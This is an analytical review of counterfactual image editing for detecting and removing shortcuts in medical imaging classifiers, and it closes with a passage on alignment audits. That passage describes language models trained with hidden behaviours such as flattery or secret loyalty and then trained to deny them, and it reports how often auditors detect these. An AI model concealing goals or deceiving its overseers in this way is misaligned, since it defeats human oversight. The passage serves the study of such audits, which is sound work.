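They also used heat maps to see where the models looked. When the TorchXRayVision (NIH) model scored a disease that RoentMod had not been asked to add, it focused on the disease RoentMod had added rather than the area where the scored disease would normally appear. This counts against the idea that a stray enlarged heart caused all the rises. However, the paper describes this result for the model with weaker evidence of shortcuts, and the maps come from selected scans with the largest and smallest changes. A third possibility is that a model raises its pneumonia score because it mistakes a mass in the upper lung for a patch of pneumonia, which can look similar.

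### Is the classifier or the editor at fault?

In *Beyond Target Scores* (Zhou, 2026), an editor enlarged a pleural effusion step by step while a fixed classifier scored 14 other findings. Those scores also changed, and tended to change more for findings that often accompany an effusion. Zhou interprets this as a fault in the editor. Cooke's team saw much the same pattern, in which adding one disease raised the scores for others, but attributed it mainly to the classifiers. The scores alone are not enough to determine which interpretation is right.

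Zhou then penalised the editor for changing the other scores. The typical change in those scores fell from 0.46 to 0.20, while the effusion progressed almost as steadily as before. But the same classifier guided the editor and measured the improvement, so the editor may partly have learned to avoid changing that classifier's scores.

The list given to Cooke's readers covered eight diseases but not the patient's age, race or position. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) shows an example in which four existing editors added edema to an X-ray. According to classifiers that estimate these attributes, three of the editors also changed the patient's apparent race, and the fourth changed the apparent age. RoentMod might make similar changes. If it made a patient look older, a model that has learned that older people are more often ill would raise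 its scores for several diseases at once. Cooke and colleagues list changes that readers can't see as a limitation of their shortcut test.

The audit compares edited scans with untouched originals, so it also lacks a baseline that went through the generator. Both foundation models tended to predict edema regardless of which disease RoentMod had added. They might be using a shortcut, or they might be responding to a faint haze or grain in all of RoentMod's images.

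Four further tests would separate most of these explanations:

1. **Split the existing results by the readers' labels.** The filter relied on those labels, so the MIMIC-CXR audit presumably used the same 100 patients. If Ark+'s cardiomegaly score still rises after adding a mass in the 50 to 65 scans whose hearts looked normal to the readers, visible cardiomegaly can't be the reason. For edema, only about eight scans would be left.
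2. **Edit the normal scans without adding a disease.** The prompt could be "no acute cardiopulmonary process", with the same strength and guidance weight. This would supply the missing baseline.
3. **Repeat the audit with an editor that protects the rest of the scan.** Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, describe one that restores the original pixels outside a learned mask. Two readers, who didn't know which method had made each image, checked 240 requests for completion, quality and unintended changes. The editor passed on all counts in 93.3% of them, so readers found unintended changes in at most 6.7%.
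4. **Use real scans with a single disease.** If real patients with a lung mass and no other finding also get high hernia scores, the editor isn't to blame. The labels would need checking, because a report may leave out a second disease.

Low agreement between readers on edema, which is also difficult to judge on real X-rays, limits the first test. Agreement was moderate to high for most diseases.

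### When one disease is evidence for another

Even if the edits were perfect, a higher score for a related disease wouldn't always be a mistake. Doctors routinely reason from one finding to another, and some researchers design classifiers to do the same. Gogineni, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *C2A*, start with a table of how often diseases occur together and let the classifier share evidence between related ones. The gains were mostly in diseases that often accompany others and are hard to locate, such as atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung). *Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2025) criticises classifiers that ignore these patterns.

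*Co-occurring Diseases Heavily Influence the Performance of Weakly Supervised Learning Models* (2022) found that a chest CT classifier trained on several diseases together was better at recognising atelectasis, apparently because atelectasis often occurs with an effusion. But a classifier trained only to find nodules scored well partly because the same patients had larger, more obvious diseases, so its accuracy was not a reliable measure of how well it found nodules.

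Whether it is sound to infer cardiomegaly from edema depends on how clearly the X-ray shows the heart's size. Suppose 20% of all patients have an enlarged heart, and 60% of patients with edema do. Edema then raises the odds of cardiomegaly from 0.25 to 1.5, a factor of six. Now suppose the heart looks normal on this X-ray, and that a normal heart is 20 times more likely to look this way than an enlarged one. The probability of cardiomegaly is then about 1.2% if we ignore the edema and about 7% if we account for it. A sound classifier could therefore raise its score a little, which could look like a large jump on the percentile scale. It shouldn't report cardiomegaly, because the heart's size can be measured on the X-ray.

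Pneumonia is different because doctors infer it from a shadow, the symptoms and the patient's history. A mass can block an airway and lead to an infection, so some increase in the pneumonia score after adding one is reasonable. A higher hernia score is much harder to justify. The inference also has to suit the patients being examined, since an association learned from hospital inpatients may be much weaker in a screening clinic.

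By the definition used for drains and markers, one disease is a shortcut for another if the developers wanted the score to reflect only the second disease. A score that rises with any serious illness could be useful in a program that decides which X-rays a radiologist should read first, but a score labelled "pneumonia" should distinguish pneumonia from other illnesses. ElixrB's pneumonia score rose sharply after the edits, yet its AUC for pneumonia on real MIMIC-CXR scans was 0.553, barely better than guessing. Poor labels may partly explain the low AUC, because the team counted uncertain mentions in the reports as negative, and the AUC on PadChest was 0.781. But the sharp rise and the low AUC together are what one would expect from a score that partly measures how ill the patient looks.

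## Retraining with edited images and testing again

After auditing the four existing models, Cooke's team trained a new classifier partly on edited X-rays to try to break the links between diseases, then audited it the same way. Other groups have used edited images to train classifiers not to rely on the X-ray view, medical devices or differences between hospitals.

### How matched pairs remove a shortcut

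The classifier trains on pairs of images that differ only in the suspect feature and carry the same label, so the feature no longer helps to predict the label. For example, the table shows what happens if every image in the most biased training set from Xing and colleagues' experiment with X-ray views gets an edited copy with the view switched and the label unchanged.

| Training set | AP images with an effusion | PA images with an effusion |
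|---|---|---|
| Original images | 31 of 5,084 (0.6%) | 664 of 820 (81.0%) |
| Originals and edited copies | 695 of 5,904 (11.8%) | 695 of 5,904 (11.8%) |

For an image *x*, its edited copy *x*′ and their shared label *y*, the training loss is

*L* = ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *y*)

where ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Suppose the patient has an effusion, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9 in the PA image and 0.1 in the AP copy. The loss is 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.41. If the classifier ignored the view and answered 0.9 both times, the loss would be 0.21.

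In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and Dash (2022) also train the classifier to give such images the same internal representation. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) combine these edits with opposite edits, which change the object itself and therefore the label.

Retraining and retesting with edited images both assume that the edits don't change the signs of disease. If a generator draws a collapsed lung whenever it adds a drain, and the edited image keeps the label "no pneumothorax", retraining teaches the classifier to ignore collapsed lungs. Reddy and colleagues note that counterfactuals get harder to generate as the unwanted correlation gets stronger, so retraining is least reliable when the correlation is strong, which is also when it is most needed.

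### Retraining against the view shortcut

Xing and colleagues compared edited copies with two simpler remedies. Upsampling repeats images with the rarer combinations of view and effusion. Standard augmentation crops, rotates, recolours or partly erases the training images. Each remedy doubled the size of the biased training set. The results below are averages over five training runs at the strongest bias, with standard deviations in brackets.

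| Training set | Flip rate when the view changes | AUC on real images | AUC on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased images only | 59.3% (± 19.7) | 0.703 (± 0.036) | 0.531 (± 0.039) |
| With upsampling | 46.8% (± 9.2) | 0.734 (± 0.024) | 0.581 (± 0.024) |
| With standard augmentation | 65.5% (± 6.2) | 0.714 (± 0.021) | 0.528 (± 0.034) |
| With edited copies | 11.5% (± 2.0) | 0.712 (± 0.042) | 0.683 (± 0.027) |

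Retraining with edited copies reduced the flip rate far more than the other remedies did. The rate also stayed low at the middle level of bias, at 10.1% compared with 25.3% for the untreated classifier.

The results on real images are much less impressive. The AUC rose by only 0.009, well within the variation between runs, and upsampling did slightly better. The real test images must have been much less biased than the training set, because with the same bias the view alone would give an AUC of about 0.96. The shortcut would therefore have helped less on these images, and a classifier that had stopped using the view should have improved on them. The untreated classifier reached 0.841 at the lowest level of bias, so there seems to have been plenty of room for improvement.

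Faulty edits could partly explain this, since some view edits probably add or remove fluid and make the copied label wrong. However, adding edited copies did no harm at the lowest level of bias, where the AUC was 0.852. The classifier may also have still relied on the view in real scans, which would be more worrying.

The paper also reports the difference in AUC between AP and PA images, which was 0.071 with edited copies and 0.030 with upsampling. The smaller gap doesn't show that upsampling removed more of the shortcut, because a classifier can't use the view to rank patients whose images all share the same view. The untreated classifiers also had almost the same gap at the lowest bias (0.081) as at the highest (0.084).

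The generators in this experiment also had an advantage that a hospital's generator might not have. Xing and colleagues built the bias into about 5,900 images for the classifier, but their generators could learn from a much larger and less biased part of the NIH collection. A hospital whose whole archive has the bias would have to train or adapt its generator on biased images too.

### RoentMod's retrained classifier

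Cooke and colleagues wanted each disease score to stop responding to other diseases. For the pneumonia score, a normal X-ray and a copy with an added hernia should have nearly the same label. They started with 10,000 normal X-rays generated by RoentGen and used RoentMod to make 16 edited versions of each, two for each of eight diseases. They trained a classifier on 136,000 of the resulting 170,000 images, together with 65,315 real NIH scans from 20,000 patients.

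RoentMod often adds diseases that nobody requested, so the researchers used the readers' findings as labels. For instance, if readers had seen an enlarged heart in 40% of the edits meant to add a mass, every edit meant to add a mass would get a cardiomegaly label of 0.4. This is a sensible correction on average, but it gives the same label to edits with enlarged hearts and edits with normal ones.

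The team compared the new classifier with TorchXRayVision (NIH), which was trained only on real NIH scans. The table gives the change in AUC on real images, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test collection | Cardiomegaly | Edema | Effusion | Pneumonia | Hernia | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, held-out patients | +4.3 | +13.5 | +4.7 | +6.8 | +10.2 | +4.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | +5.3 | +7.8 | +6.8 | +2.0 | +22.1 | −1.1 |
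| CheXpert | +6.4 | +6.0 | +2.9 | +2.4 | No labels | +1.3 |
| PadChest | +1.7 | +3.4 | +1.5 | +1.1 | +11.4 | −0.8 |

The paper's abstract reports internal gains of 3 to 19%, which match the results table in the 2025 preprint, but the table in the published version gives gains of about 4 to 14 points. The abstract also reports external gains of 1 to 11% for five of six diseases, which match the PadChest results.

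Detection did improve, but the gains may have little to do with shortcuts. The three largest gains on NIH images were for edema, hernia and pneumonia, the three rarest of the six diseases in that collection. Its 64,628 adult PA scans include only 191 hernias and 268 cases of edema, according to the preprint by Cooke and colleagues. RoentMod supplied thousands of examples of each, using what RoentGen had learned from MIMIC-CXR. Extra examples of a rare disease should help even a classifier that uses no shortcuts.

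The comparison can't separate these explanations because TorchXRayVision (NIH) is another group's model with its own training procedure. A fairer comparison would be to train the same network on the same real scans alone, and again with generated images that aren't matched in pairs. The team also chose its training settings by testing small trial models on the full NIH collection, including scans it later used for the final test. This may have slightly inflated the NIH results.

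In the second audit, adding one disease had much less effect on the scores for the others. The classifier still overestimated pneumonia when RoentMod added a mass, and cardiomegaly when it added edema. The classifier also began to underestimate one disease when another was present.

This fault comes from the training images. From each normal X-ray, RoentMod made two images with an effusion and two with a mass, but it was never prompted to add both to the same image. The classifier therefore learned to treat a visible mass as evidence against an effusion. This matters in hospitals, where the sickest patients often have several diseases at once. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several diseases to the same image or recalibrating the scores. The first seems better, because the classifier would then be trained on masses both with and without an effusion.

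### Letting a teacher judge the edits

Matched pairs require the developer to name the shortcut first. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, avoid this with a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation:

1. A generator alters each training image until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher compares the two images and decides whether the object itself has changed. If it has, the edit is a true counterfactual. If only something else has changed, the edit is false.
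3. False counterfactuals go into the training set with the original label.
4. The classifier trains again, and the cycle repeats.

The teacher can be a person who knows the subject but not machine learning. But in most of the experiments, the teacher was an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the unwanted correlation.

The team measured accuracy separately for the four combinations of class and shortcut, then averaged the four results. One test used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the classifier should detect cancer but can use differences between hospitals instead. With 1,000 images and a strong correlation between cancer and hospital, retraining raised the average from 55.3% to 78.7%. Another test used 1,507 images of follicles from rat ovaries. The correct class depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but follicle size matches the correct class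 in 82% of the images. Retraining raised the average on this test from 65.9% to 83.9%.

In a control experiment on simple pictures of squares, a teacher that accepted or rejected edits at random reduced the classifier to chance performance, confirming that the teacher's judgment matters. When Bender and colleagues replaced their generator with Weng and colleagues' FastDiME, the Camelyon17 average fell to 50.8%, below the untreated classifier's.

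The oracle limits how far these results apply in practice, because a hospital with enough unbiased data to train one could use the same data to train the classifier. Human teachers wouldn't need such data, but the team tested them only on the squares. A pathologist might also struggle to tell whether an edit changed the signs of cancer or a scanner's faint colour cast.

### Steering the edits with an artefact detector

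Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, prevent bad edits instead of sorting them afterwards. As in Bender and colleagues' method, the classifier steers a diffusion model towards the opposite diagnosis. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, it steers the edit towards changing the shortcut. DeCoDEx therefore adds a separate detector that pushes the generator to leave the shortcut as it was. At each step, the generator reduces

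*L* = *λ*_c · *L*_class + *λ*_d · *L*_det + *λ*_p · *L*_perc

The first term rewards a changed diagnosis, the second rewards an unchanged shortcut, and the third rewards similarity to the original image. The weights *λ* balance the terms.

The team put a black dot on the CheXpert images of 90% of patients with an effusion and 10% of healthy patients. They then added 200 edited images to the training set. For comparison, they used Group-DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the most errors but requires labels showing which images have the dot. The table gives accuracy on held-out images, with the two rarer groups first.

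| Training | Effusion, no dot | Healthy, dot | Effusion, dot | Healthy, no dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2% | 8% | 97% | 100% |
| Ordinary, with edits made without the detector | 0% | 16.6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary, with DeCoDEx edits | 12.1% | 53.1% | 90.6% | 98.0% |
| Group-DRO | 61.8% | 56.0% | 90% | 88.0% |
| Group-DRO, with DeCoDEx edits | 70.2% | 60.9% | 91.0% | 80.3% |

The detector clearly improves the edits, but retraining on them is far from a complete fix. The retrained classifier still missed 88% of effusions without a dot, and Group-DRO did much better without any generated images. When real support devices replaced the dot, 600 edited images raised accuracy by only about one point in each of the two rarer groups. Devices are also harder to detect because they vary in shape and position, and the device detector's accuracy ranged from 79% to 92% across the four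 groups.

### When one generator supplies the training and the test

If the same generator makes the images for both retraining and the second audit, the flip rate may fall only because the classifier has adapted to that generator. The view experiment's counts show how this could happen.

In the enlarged training set, the originals are real scans and the copies are generated. If the generator leaves a trace that the classifier can detect, the classifier could learn to report an effusion whenever the patient's original scan was PA, which means the image is either real and PA or generated and AP. This rule gives the right answer for 11,434 of the 11,808 training images, or 97%.

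An audit with the same generator would compare a real PA scan with its generated AP copy. A classifier following this rule would report an effusion in both, so the flip rate would be zero even though its output on real scans depends entirely on the view. There is no evidence that Xing and colleagues' classifier learned this rule, but a similar one would explain why the flip rate fell so far while the AUC on real images hardly changed.

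Xing and colleagues recognise the general danger. Their appendix says that they made the training copies with one version of RadCF and the audit images with a second, in which they had also adapted the autoencoder, but the main text says that the training copies came from the second version too. Even if they did use two versions, both appear to come from the same base model, so the images from each may contain similar traces.

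Comparing each edited scan with one that went through the generator unedited would expose the rule above. Both images would carry the generator's trace, so the prediction would flip every time the view changed. Developers can also add scans that went through the generator unedited to the training set, so that a trace no longer reveals which images have had their view switched.

Cooke and colleagues used RoentMod for both training and the second audit. They also judged the second audit against the readers' disease rates, which had already served as training labels. The classifier had therefore been trained to give those answers on that kind of image, so its improvement is weak evidence of how it classifies images from real patients with one disease.

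### A fair second test

A fair test needs evidence that doesn't depend on the generator used for retraining. It could come from:

- **Another generator**, with a different architecture, autoencoder and training data. A new set of random starting noise or a lightly adapted copy of the first generator isn't enough.
- **Real images from another hospital**, preferably including the rare combinations, such as a drain without a pneumothorax. A hospital with the same bias would reward the shortcut again.
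- **A planted shortcut**, with test images in which the developer knows which ones contain it. The score should be separate for each combination of disease and shortcut.

Bender et al. and Fathi et al. meet this standard, since they controlled the shortcut in most of their experiments and scored the separate groups without edited images. Cooke et al. meet it for general accuracy, which they tested on CheXpert and PadChest, but not for their claim that retraining removed the shortcuts. Xing et al. planted a shortcut and also tested on real images, but their results on real images don't confirm the repair that their results on edited images suggest.

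Jin and colleagues tested on real images from another hospital. Their method, MaskMedPaint, keeps the part of the image needed for the diagnosis and repaints the rest in the style of the new hospital, which it learns from a small number of unlabelled images. For a classifier transferred from MIMIC-CXR to NIH images, retraining raised the AUC from 0.490 to 0.546. The 95% intervals don't overlap, so the gain is probably real, but the classifier was still only slightly better than chance. On the skin photographs with rulers, retraining raised accuracy on the target images from 0.146 to 0.344. Blacking out everything except the lesion gave a higher accuracy, 0.385, without needing a generator.

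## How much assurance an audit gives

A classifier fails an audit if its score moves when the suspect feature changes, and passes otherwise. How much to trust either result depends on how often such audits catch a real shortcut, how often they raise a false alarm, and how likely a shortcut was before the audit.

### What failed and clean results imply

Bayes' rule combines these numbers. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the classifier relies on the shortcut. The detection rate *d* is the share of shortcut-reliant classifiers that fail the audit, and the false alarm rate *a* is the share of sound ones that fail. Then

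P(shortcut | failed) = *p* · *d* / (*p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *a*)

P(shortcut | clean) = *p* · (1 − *d*) / (*p* · (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *a*))

Suppose that 30% of pneumothorax classifiers rely on chest drains, and that an audit has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. (These rates are invented.) A classifier that fails the audit then has a 79% chance of relying on drains, and one that passes has a 4.5% chance, so both results are useful.

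The reliability of a failed result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If collateral changes raise that rate to 30%, the probability that a failure reflects a real shortcut drops from 79% to 56%. Testing more features also makes a false alarm more likely. With ten features and independent false alarm rates of 10%, a sound classifier fails at least one test 65% of the time. A failed test is therefore worth repeating with another generator or on real images before retraining the classifier.

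A bigger problem is that a clean result is evidence only about the shortcuts the audit tested. An audit of drains gives the same result whether or not the classifier also relies on, say, a scanner's noise. For the noise, *d* and *a* are therefore equal, so the terms (1 − *d*) and (1 − *a*) cancel, and a clean audit leaves the probability that the classifier relies on it unchanged. The table adds a 40% chance that the classifier relies on some shortcut that isn't on the auditor's list.

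| | Listed shortcut | Unlisted shortcut | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 30% | 40% | 58% |
| Clean audit of the list | 4.5% | 40% | 43% |
| Clean audit of the list with a perfect test | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Clean audit of the list, and open discovery finds nothing | 4.5% | 27% | 30% |

The last row assumes that open discovery, in which experts look for differences between generated images, would find half of all unlisted shortcuts and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. Adding even this mediocre search gains more than 10 points, compared with about 3 from perfecting the test of the listed features.

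The calculation treats listed and unlisted shortcuts as independent, but a carelessly assembled dataset probably contains several shortcuts. In practice, then, finding none of the listed shortcuts should slightly lower suspicion of unlisted ones, and finding one should raise it.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can't directly measure how often audits detect shortcuts in hospital classifiers, because nobody knows which of those classifiers use shortcuts. The available estimates therefore come from classifiers with planted shortcuts.

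Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations other than heat maps, and one result illustrates the second row of the table. They used concept activation, which measures a network's sensitivity to a named concept. When they tested for the planted hospital tag or stripes, the method identified the faulty networks without flagging the sound ones. It was less reliable for the blur, even when they tested for it. When they tested only for medical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish a faulty network from a sound one.

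Heat maps were more prone to false alarms. The team scored each map's similarity to one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the simplest kind of map on hand X-rays, faulty networks scored 0.65 and sound ones 0.56. On dog photographs, the sound networks scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. In the user study, people who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 4 out of 5 when they saw only the predictions, and still gave them 3 when they also saw an explanation. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to score explanation methods on unknown shortcuts, and reached the more hopeful conclusion that some may be effective.

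There is less evidence for generated counterfactuals. When Fathi and colleagues added a black dot to chest X-rays as a shortcut, edits guided only by the classifier mostly changed the dot, so anyone who looked at them would probably have noticed it. But a dot in the middle of an X-ray is about as easy to spot as a shortcut can be.

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, compared five methods on harder shortcuts outside medicine. One task was to classify the brightness of a small square when the brightness of the background matched the label in 98% of the training images. The other was to recognise blond hair when hair colour was correlated with sex. They counted an edit as valid if it changed the predictions of both the classifier and a second network trained to imitate it, which excludes most adversarial noise. The share of valid edits ranged from 0% to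 36% on the squares and from 12% to 92% on the faces. FastDiME, which Weng and colleagues used to remove pacemakers and drains, reached 6.5% on the squares and 12% on the faces.

These figures are the share of images that yield a usable pair, not detection rates. Even a rate of 6.5% would give an expert 65 usable pairs from every thousand images, which could be plenty. Bender also helped develop the two methods that did best, so an independent comparison would be useful. But the rates vary so widely between methods that readers can infer very little about an audit's quality from the fact that it used counterfactual images.

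Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, come closer to providing the numbers needed for Bayes' rule. They trained a classifier to sort chest X-ray studies into normal and abnormal, using the image and the report together, and planted a hospital marker as a sign of abnormality in 6% of the studies. Their method edits the image and the text until the prediction changes, then restores the original image or the original text separately to show how much each contributed. It flags the prediction for review if the balance between the two is unusual for that classifier. With the threshold set at the most unusual tenth, it flagged every tested prediction that followed the marker and none of the others. The edits overlapped well with the marker (0.84, where 1 is perfect).

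Each group had only ten studies at most, and the long-run false alarm rate is very unlikely to be zero. The threshold is meant to flag the most unusual tenth of a reference set of 100 studies, only four of which had the marker. The method should therefore also flag roughly 6% of ordinary studies. If 6% of incoming studies carry the marker, about half of all flags would be false.

The method is also best suited to rare shortcuts. If a shortcut drives most of a classifier's predictions, relying on it is normal for that classifier and doesn't stand out. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss common shortcuts, and drains could easily be among them.

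In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) found a previously unreported shortcut, which nobody had planted, in a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars on railways. They used a ready-made dictionary of 6,144 visual features to edit photographs, then ranked the features by how many edits flipped the classifier's prediction. A feature automatically labelled "tracks" ranked high, with 40 confirmed flips. The edited pictures showed that it represented a central view down a receding line. Retraining the classifier against this shortcut raised its average accuracy across the four combinations of car and track from 96.4% to 97.2%.

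The last row of the table requires this kind of search. But the dictionary came from everyday photographs, so an auditor of X-ray classifiers might have to train both a dictionary and a generator first. An easier alternative is to group images automatically by their heat maps and look for odd groups. Hospital data usually have complex features and very few of the revealing combinations, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that this method worked poorly under both conditions.

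### Explaining one opaque model with another

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue that generative methods use one black box to explain another. When an edited scan changes the classifier's answer, the cause could be the classifier's decision rule, the patterns the generator learned, or an artefact of the search for the edit. They also think realism is the wrong goal for an audit, because an auditor should want to see a small change that makes the classifier report disease even when the change looks nothing like disease.

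Their alternative uses only the classifier and real images:

1. Take the training scans that the classifier calls diseased. For each one, cover parts of the scan in many combinations to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the answer "diseased" and without which the answer changes.
2. Take a scan that the classifier calls healthy, and find the diseased scan most similar to it.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the centre of the other scan's pixel set.
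4. Shift the pixels inside the rectangle, step by step, towards the values in that set until the classifier answers "diseased". If it never does, try a larger rectangle.

The team tried this on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 skin photographs. When only small changes to the image counted, the method changed the classifier's prediction for 85% of the brain images and 67% of the skin photographs. Two generative methods changed fewer predictions within the same limits. When larger changes counted too, the generative methods changed the prediction for more of the skin photographs than the team's method did, often by replacing much of the picture. The images from one of the generators were also much more alike than the originals, which Kelly and colleagues take as evidence that the generator had learned a simple shortcut of its own.

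The objection is strong against counterfactual explanations, where the search decides what to change. It is weaker when the auditor asks for a specific change, because people can inspect the resulting picture. If the drain has gone and nothing else has changed, it doesn't matter how the generator removed it. Control classifiers can expose artefacts that no reader would notice, and specialists can look for unintended changes. For some features, a program can make or check the edit, as DeGrave and colleagues did with pink skin. In Bender and colleagues' retraining method, a program can also replace the human teacher, using known outlines to check whether an edit changed a meaningful part of the image. An attribute checker is a weaker reply to the objection because it adds a third opaque model.

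The classifier-only method also has gaps. It counts a small change that flips the classifier's answer as a success, so adversarial noise would pass too. A scan with a shifted rectangle is unlike anything in the training data, so the images can be unnatural even without a generator. The method is useful for showing how small a change at a given spot can flip the classifier, but it doesn't produce an X-ray with a drain removed. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images helpful.

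### Tests that need no generator

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, leave the images alone and vary the classifier instead. They were interested in age, which affects the whole image and is also a real risk factor for many diseases. They therefore count age as a shortcut only if using it makes the classifier less fair without considerably improving its performance. Their test has four steps:

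1. Train the classifier with a second output that predicts the patient's age. One setting controls whether training encourages the network to keep information about age or to discard it. The team used 25 values of this setting and five training runs for each, which gave 125 classifiers.
2. Freeze each network and measure how accurately a simple model can predict age from its internal representation.
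3. Measure how much each classifier's error rates vary with age.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two. If the networks that hold more information about age are also the less fair ones, the classifiers are using age as a shortcut.

The team tried the test on effusion, with three versions of the training data. In the first, patients with an effusion were 11 years older on average than those without, and the correlation was −0.67. (It is negative because a smaller error in predicting age means more information about age.) In the original data, where the gap was three years, it was −0.22. In data balanced by age it was 0.12, which was not significant. The test therefore tracked the bias the team had introduced. The AUC did not reveal this bias, since classifiers trained on the most biased data scored 0.901, slightly higher than the 0.882 of those trained on the original data.

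The experiment also shows that a network can hold information without using it in a harmful way. Brown and colleagues compared classifiers whose networks predicted age about equally well. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training, and by 47% after biased training. An auditor who only checks whether age can be predicted from the network would judge the classifiers from balanced and biased training the same.

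Negative results deserve some caution. In a test of a skin classifier, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the classifier missed acne much more often in older patients. The correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), so the team concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Yet an only slightly stronger correlation, −0.22 (p = 0.016), had counted as a detection for effusion in the original data.

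Cooke and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they object that it is unclear how to repair a shortcut once this kind of test has found it. When Brown and colleagues found that an enlarged-heart classifier was using race as a shortcut, some of the 125 versions of the classifier were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so a developer could switch to one of those.

| Test | What it needs | Main weakness |
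|---|---|---|
| Edited images | A generator for that type of scan, and checks on the edits | Collateral changes, and features the generator can't draw |
| Shortcut testing | The training data and code, labels for the feature, and many retrained copies | Tests the training setup, not the finished classifier, and doesn't measure how strong the reliance is |
| Covering a region | An outline of the region | Unnatural images, and no way to tell which feature in the region mattered |
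| Matched real images | Enough scans with rare combinations, and sound labels | The patients may differ in other ways |

Edited images are most useful where matched real ones are scarce. Shortcut testing is valuable for features that nobody can see, because it needs only a label for each patient. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which networks predicted a patient's race from scans although experts could see no sign of it. It also describes earlier work by the same team, in which classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans used sex and race as shortcuts. A generator might be able to change such a feature, but no radiologist could confirm that it had.

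### Medical models that read text as well as images

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and produces a text answer. It can use the same shortcuts as an ordinary classifier, and it can also base its answer on the wording of the question alone. Testers can check for this second shortcut without a generator by replacing the image.

Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, asked four models the same 400 medical questions with the real image, a grey rectangle, the real image cut into shuffled squares, or no image. The first model in the table is a general model, and the other three are further-trained versions of it.

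| Model | Real image | Grey image | Shuffled image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Rewarded for correct answers to text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Rewarded for correct answers to image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

The third model was trained on questions with images, yet its score fell only four points when the image was missing. Its training rewarded correct answers regardless of how the model reached them, which seems to have made it better at guessing.

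CORAL is the team's attempt to fix the problem. During training, it received an extra reward if its answer changed when a similar image with a different label replaced the original. Its accuracy was 6.7 points higher than the starting model's, and the share of questions answered wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one fell from 14% to 6%. But CORAL gave the same answer to the real and the shuffled image 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the starting model, so by that measure it was less sensitive to the image. The team reports this result, as well as some overlap between the training and test benchmarks.

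In a larger comparison, Zafar and colleagues replaced each image with a similar real one. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical questions and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. This contrast probably overstates the problem. As the paper describes the selection, the replacement image had a different answer to its own question, but not necessarily to the question the model was asked. Some pairs in the training pools also had a similarity of 1.00, so they may have been the same picture. The drops in accuracy with grey and missing images are easier to interpret.

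Testers can run this kind of audit on a commercial model without seeing its internals. Hasić and colleagues tested Qwen3.8 Omni Flash through its public interface on 47 dermatology cases. The text descriptions accounted for 30% of the measured influence in the cases where they were shortest and 53% where they were longest. Nobody knows the right split for these cases, so the result shows that the method runs on such a model but doesn't establish its accuracy there.

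### From image classifiers to alignment audits

*RATE* (2024) applies counterfactual testing to alignment by examining reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If a reward model favours long answers over correct ones, for example, the language model will learn to write long answers. *RATE* rewrites answers to change one attribute and estimates the effect on the reward. It then rewrites the rewrites to check whether the first rewrite changed anything else, much like the reversibility test for scans.

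Larger audits of language models have also used planted flaws. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a particular country, and then trained them not to admit to it. A language model acting as the auditor questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

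The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activations helped less, and one of them lowered the rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but didn't help the auditor.

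Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so it provides these detection rates but no false alarm rate. If, for illustration, the false alarm rate were 10% and the chance of a hidden behaviour before the audit were 20%, a clean audit would lower that chance to 15% with conversation alone and to 10% with the best tool. At these detection rates, a clean result is weak reassurance even about the kinds of behaviour the benchmark covers.

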